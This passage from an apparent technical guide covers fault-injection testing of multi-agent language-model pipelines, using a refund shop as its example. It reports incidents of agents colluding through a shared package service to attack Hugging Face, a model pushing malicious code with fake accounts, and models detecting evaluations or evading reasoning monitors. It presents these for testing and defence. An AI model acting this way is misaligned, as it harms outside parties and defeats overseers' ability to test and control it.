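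The pipeline therefore has to record sources as it runs. He and Yu propose checking the cut twice, once when choosing the voters and again after the vote, using the sources the voters consulted. The second check matters because agents may change sources during a run. If the tracking page times out, verifier 3 may sensibly turn to the order database, so that three verifiers now rely on it. The resulting votes look the same as usual.

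### A shared-root injection test

The structural cut is a prediction that fault injection can test. The following procedure is based on He and Yu's definitions, but they did not run it as an experiment.

1. Choose requests that the shop should refuse and that the verifiers nearly always refuse in clean runs.
2. List the roots and the verifiers that each one reaches, and calculate the cut.
3. Corrupt one root at a time so that it supports paying the refund, and count the votes that change.
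4. Corrupt the roots in pairs and count again.
5. Compare the smallest number of corrupted roots that makes the shop pay with the predicted cut.

To test whether several agents depend on the same source, the tester has to corrupt that source or every reply it returns. An interceptor that alters one verifier's database call tests only that verifier. Some votes will change between runs even without an injected fault, so only changes beyond that level count as effects of the fault.

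For the shop's five verifiers, with three votes required, the results might look like this invented table.

| Corrupted source | Votes predicted to change | Votes that change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Paid |
| Tracking page | 3, 4 | 3 | Refused |
| Photograph | 5 | 5 | Refused |
| Tracking page and photograph | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | Refused |

The predicted cut was 2, meaning that two components would have to fail to make the shop pay, but a database fault alone is enough. Verifiers 3 and 4 both take the tracking number from the order database and use it to look up the parcel on the courier's page. When the database returns the customer's previous order, the page shows the correct arrival time for the wrong parcel. The shop can fix this by taking the tracking number from the courier's dispatch email instead.

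The type of corruption determines whether the test finds this link. If the tester had changed only the delivery date in the database, the tracking number would have been right and verifiers 3 and 4 would have voted to refuse. Returning a complete but wrong order is a better test because it changes every field that another agent might use.

The link could easily be missing from ordinary logs too. At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues took dependencies from call graphs, which record the services that handled a request but not how individual pieces of data moved between them. A similar record for verifier 3 would list the database and the tracking page as two separate sources.

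Verifier 4 refused even when the tracking page showed a false date, perhaps because the date contradicted the customer's message. This refusal isn't a good reason for the shop to raise the cut, because the verifier resisted only one false date and might accept another that fits the message better.

Ten roots give 10 single faults and 45 pairs, and each needs many runs. Testers should run the single faults first because, if the predicted cut is 2, any single root that makes the shop pay proves the prediction wrong. Testing the pairs shows only whether the shop is as vulnerable as predicted.

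A tester can corrupt a shared database, prompt template or set of planner instructions, but can't make a shared base model misread a date on command. The best substitute is probably to rerun past requests that the model usually gets wrong and count how many verifiers fail on the same request.

### A channel that the design did not include

A list of roots can also omit a way that agents influence one another. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research found in records that OpenAI let them examine.

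OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had set up in a shared service for installing software. About 700 joined the attack. The service wasn't designed to stop its users from communicating. A diagram of the test would have shown the service as a tool that every agent used, and a tester would probably have considered only what might happen if it supplied faulty software.

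The incident shows how badly a bound on *f* can fail when it comes from testing agents separately. Suppose a tester had run each agent alone and found that one in 100 would join such an attack. If the agents were independent, the tester would expect about 12 of 1,200 to join, and a design that tolerated 30 would seem more than adequate. But in the incident the agents could communicate, so their choices were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

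In He and Yu's model, a voter's own mistake affects only that voter. But if agents can communicate, one agent's bad idea can become a shared cause of error for every agent that reads it. METR's investigators found that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. If agents like these were voting, the structural cut could be 1 even if each had its own model and its own evidence.

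The figures don't give a general rate, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the ones that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They also had more in common than the board. One internal model was the main one involved, and many agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some of the counts are approximate. The isolation that would have justified treating the agents as independent failed, but they weren't voting, so this wasn't a quorum failure.

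A tester can look for undeclared channels by listing every service that one agent can write to and another can read, including caches, logs and package stores. The tester can then give one agent a harmless, distinctive phrase and search the other agents' records for it. Some of the test tasks should be impossible, because an agent that can finish its work alone has little reason to look for other agents.

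## Locating the fault and running the test safely

Searching for a planted phrase works only if the pipeline keeps a full record of what each agent read, wrote and did. The same record helps a tester find where a failed run went wrong.

### Recording a run and lining it up with a clean one

A trace is the log of a complete run. It consists of spans, one for each operation, such as a model call or a message. Each span has a start time, a duration and a link to the larger step it belongs to.

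*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov et al., 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records traces and injects faults at the same points. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A developer marks the start of the run, its phases, each agent's turn, and the messages, tool calls and model calls within a turn. Each message's span, or entry in the trace, contains its sender, recipient and identifier, a short preview, and a hash for checking whether two messages are identical.

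The tester records a run without the fault and then a run with it. If the fault delays the worker's message to the verifier, the span for that message can stay in the same place in the trace, with extra fields for the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. The tester can then compare the two traces to find where they first differ. The tool doesn't yet do this comparison automatically.

The first difference between a faulty trace and a clean one may have nothing to do with the fault, because clean runs also differ from each other. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each. In a demonstration with two agents, runs took 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software, the mean increase was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6. They interpret this as a small delay that cascades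 through later steps, but much of the slowdown could be ordinary variation. A one-second pause doesn't change the text that the agents read, and the gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few very long runs raised the mean. Comparing clean runs with one another would show how much they vary, but they don't report that comparison.

### Why knowing the fault doesn't settle the cause

A tester knows which fault they injected, but not whether or how it caused the failure, and each possible explanation calls for a different repair. Suppose the tester removes the delivery date from the worker's evidence and the shop refunds the coat. The verifier may have approved the refund without detecting the gap. Or it may have detected the gap and sent the planner a request for help, and the planner may have restarted the task with instructions that left out the refund rule. The pipeline might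 also have paid even without the fault, as it sometimes does in clean runs.

The tester can distinguish them by restoring one message at a time. They replay the failed run up to the planner's new instructions, put the refund rule back, and run the agents from that point many times. If wrong payments become rare, the instructions are a good place for a repair.

In daily operation, somebody has to infer the fault from the trace. Injecting faults makes it possible to measure how well this works, because the tester knows which fault was injected. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built AgentChaosBench to do this (it is unrelated to AgentChaos, the tool that alters model replies). They ran five agent applications on five inputs each, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types, which gave 275 traces. They removed every sign of the injection and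 asked language models to rank the likely faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option.

The best of the five models, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the traces that had a known location, and got both the fault type and the location right in 22%. The table shows how often the right fault was among its first three guesses.

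| Fault | Traces with the fault in the top three, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Same tool call repeated | 2 |
| Guardrail bypassed | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | 0 |

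The first two faults leave an explicit error in the trace. For the other eight, the model succeeded in 38 of 200 traces, or 19%. It could have done as well by always listing "no fault" and picking its other two guesses at random.

Some of the faults the model missed would be easy for ordinary code to find. The model was given a compact version of each trace that listed every operation's duration and how many times an identical call occurred, yet it rarely identified a repeated call. Zhang and colleagues leave a simple rule-based detector to future work. Repetition can be normal (in one trace, the agent framework checked its own queue 1,591 times), so such a detector would still need a clean run for comparison.

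Giving the models a clean run of the same input helped with faults that show up as a change in size or time. Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, put the right answer in its top three 55 percentage points more often for oversized responses and 35 points more often for slow tools. The clean run didn't help with a bypassed guardrail, where a check approves a request it should have blocked. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guardrail also approves harmless requests in the clean run. If so, the injected approval changed nothing in those cases, and there was no fault to detect. The low score for this fault may therefore be due more to the test cases than to the models.

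In AgentChaos, fixed rules identified the fault about 52% of the time and a language model about 47%. Accuracy was 4.3% for truncated replies, the most harmful fault, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead. The two projects' percentages aren't comparable because the projects used different faults, but both found that faults with obvious signs were the easiest to diagnose.

### When a language model can judge the traces

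Locating a fault requires reading the traces, which contain too much text for people to read in full. Half of the traces in AgentChaosBench were longer than about 108,000 tokens. Shortening each span to one line cut the cost of DeepSeek's diagnoses from $16.45 to $1.91 without lowering its accuracy.

Code should check everything it can, such as whether the ledger shows a refund or whether a required field is empty. A language model can help with the rest, such as whether the evidence supports the decision. Before relying on the model's labels, the tester should run it on traces with known faults and on clean traces, with the injection markers removed from both. The clean traces matter because real faults are rare. DeepSeek wrongly reported a fault in three of 25 clean traces. At that rate, if 1% of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests encountered a fault, the model would raise nearly 1,200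 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

Single labels are also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek again on the same traces, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. A judge like this can compare two versions of a pipeline over hundreds of runs, but its verdict on a single run is weak evidence. More capable models may well do better, and the shop can check by giving them the same test.

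A judge's misses are harder to find than its false alarms, because nobody looks at what it passed over. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for test runs in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The first search, by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a further incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to rule out that the search misses almost half. A tester should therefore have people read a random sample of the traces that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

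### Staging or production

Chaos engineers prefer to experiment on the live service, but in their usual example the failure only makes a film start from the beginning instead of where the viewer left off. An agent that is given a false delivery date in a test may act on it by sending an email, spending money or deleting a record, and some of these actions can't be undone.

A test can affect the public even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case,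 the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The challenge invited hacking and the model ran without its usual safeguards, so these rates don't apply to a refund pipeline. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also draws a lesson that does apply, which is that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Telling the agents that they are in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside, isn't enough. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet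 access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Before starting any agent, the tester can run a plain script in the sandbox that tries to open an outside web page and send an email to an outside address, and go ahead only if both attempts fail.

For the refund pipeline, the safeguards depend on what each action does.

| Action | In staging | In a limited production test |
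|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Use a copy of the database | Allow it |
| Change an order's status | Change the copy | Allow it, after testing that a program can restore the old status |
| Delete a record | Delete it from the copy | Hide the record and delete it after the test |
| Pay a refund | Use a test payment service with its own ledger | Hold the payment until a member of staff approves it |
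| Email a customer | Deliver to an internal inbox | Hold the email until a member of staff approves it |

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends keeping these experiments out of production. It recommends running one at least every month and holding a "game day" every quarter, when staff deliberately cause failures in a production-like environment and practise responding. Before testing each scenario, the team should write down which fallback should start, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take. A failed test should block the release of a new version. A companion page, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, recommends turning every production incident into a permanent test. Teams can choose either a shared staging system, which catches new faults sooner, or a separate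 one, which limits the damage while they explore.

This is sensible advice, but AWS gives no evidence for the monthly interval, and it sells the fault injection service it recommends. Testing after every change of model, prompt or tool probably matters more than testing monthly. A test that blocks releases also needs enough runs to avoid blocking them by chance. If the pipeline's true success rate under a fault is 80% and the test requires at least 19 successes in 25 runs, it will block 22% of releases even when the pipeline has not got worse.

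Simulated customers in staging don't behave like real ones, as Netflix's engineers pointed out. The shop can reduce this problem by sending copies of real requests to a second pipeline whose payments and emails are discarded. People can also stand in for customers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory environment interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands.

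If the shop still wants to test in production, it can start by injecting the fault into 1% of requests and comparing them with another 1% without the fault. Each group would get 100 requests a month, so it would take about three months to collect the 290 per group needed to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. Production tests of this size are better for confirming a result from staging than for finding a new one.

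The conditions for stopping the test should rely on records that the agents don't write, such as the payments ledger. The test might end at the first approved refund that breaks the rule, or when the held payments reach a fixed sum. When Netflix stops making a service return errors, the next request succeeds, but an agent that has read a false delivery date still has it in its conversation, and perhaps in its long-term memory, after the injector is switched off. To roll back, the shop has to stop the affected runs, cancel their pending retries, restore the records and erase whatever the agents saved, then restart those requests from the beginning.

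### Agents that recognise a test

The fifth assumption is that being tested doesn't change how a system behaves. That was reasonable for servers, but language models can consider whether they are in a test, and recent ones often do. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming" and warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning.

Models' awareness of being evaluated seems to be growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's November report on testing its newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already cautioned in its September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability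 across settings.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the setting is simulated. The shop's verifier has therefore still failed if it approves a bad refund and notes that "this looks like a test".

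Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did better because of their training or because they were aware of being tested.

These studies involved conspicuous temptations, so they don't show how often an agent would suspect that a missing delivery date was a test. Injected faults can be conspicuous too, if every delay lasts exactly 15 seconds or every customer is called Test User. It's also unclear which way recognition would bias the result. A suspicious verifier might check more carefully than usual, or it might approve an £80 refund because it thinks the money isn't real. Suspicion can also disrupt a team directly. With no traitor present, groups agreed less often if they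 had been warned about traitors.

### Checking the experiment itself

A placebo injection tests whether intervening changes the result even without a fault. The interceptor stops the worker's message, waits as long as it would for a real fault, and delivers a reworded version with every fact intact. Suppose the pipeline succeeds in 80% of clean runs, 74% of placebo runs and 40% of runs with the date removed. Then the missing date accounts for 34 points of the drop and the intervention for six. Reliably detecting a placebo effect this small takes nearly 770 runs in each group, more than detecting the fault's effect does, so it makes sense to measure the placebo effect once for each type of intervention.

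The tester can also check whether an agent could tell that injected faults are tests. They save what an agent had read up to the moment of the fault, in both injected and real cases, and ask a separate copy of the model which cases were tests. The live agent never sees the question, so the question can't make it suspicious. If the copy does no better than guessing, the faults are probably not obvious, although a model that recognised the tests but hid this would give the same result.

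Copying faults from real logs makes them harder to recognise, but injecting the faulty message alone may not reproduce the failure. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, describes a coding agent whose software summarised a long conversation but left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent forgot its edits and drew up a new plan. Such bugs are hard to reproduce because they may depend on a long conversation, the state of the files and a particular series of replies. A tester who injects the bad summary into a short, simple task may therefore see no failure, and needs to copy the preceding conversation and the files as well.

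The most direct check is to compare injected faults with the same faults when they occur naturally. The shop can search its past traces for cases where evidence reached the verifier without a delivery date, and see how often it paid. If it paid wrongly in 30% of those cases but in only 10% of the injected ones, the test is too easy or the agents are treating it as a test. The search has to cover all the traces, including successful runs, because customer complaints contain only the failures. The natural cases may also involve harder requests, such as orders split across several parcels, so the tester should inject the fault into similar requests before comparing the rates.
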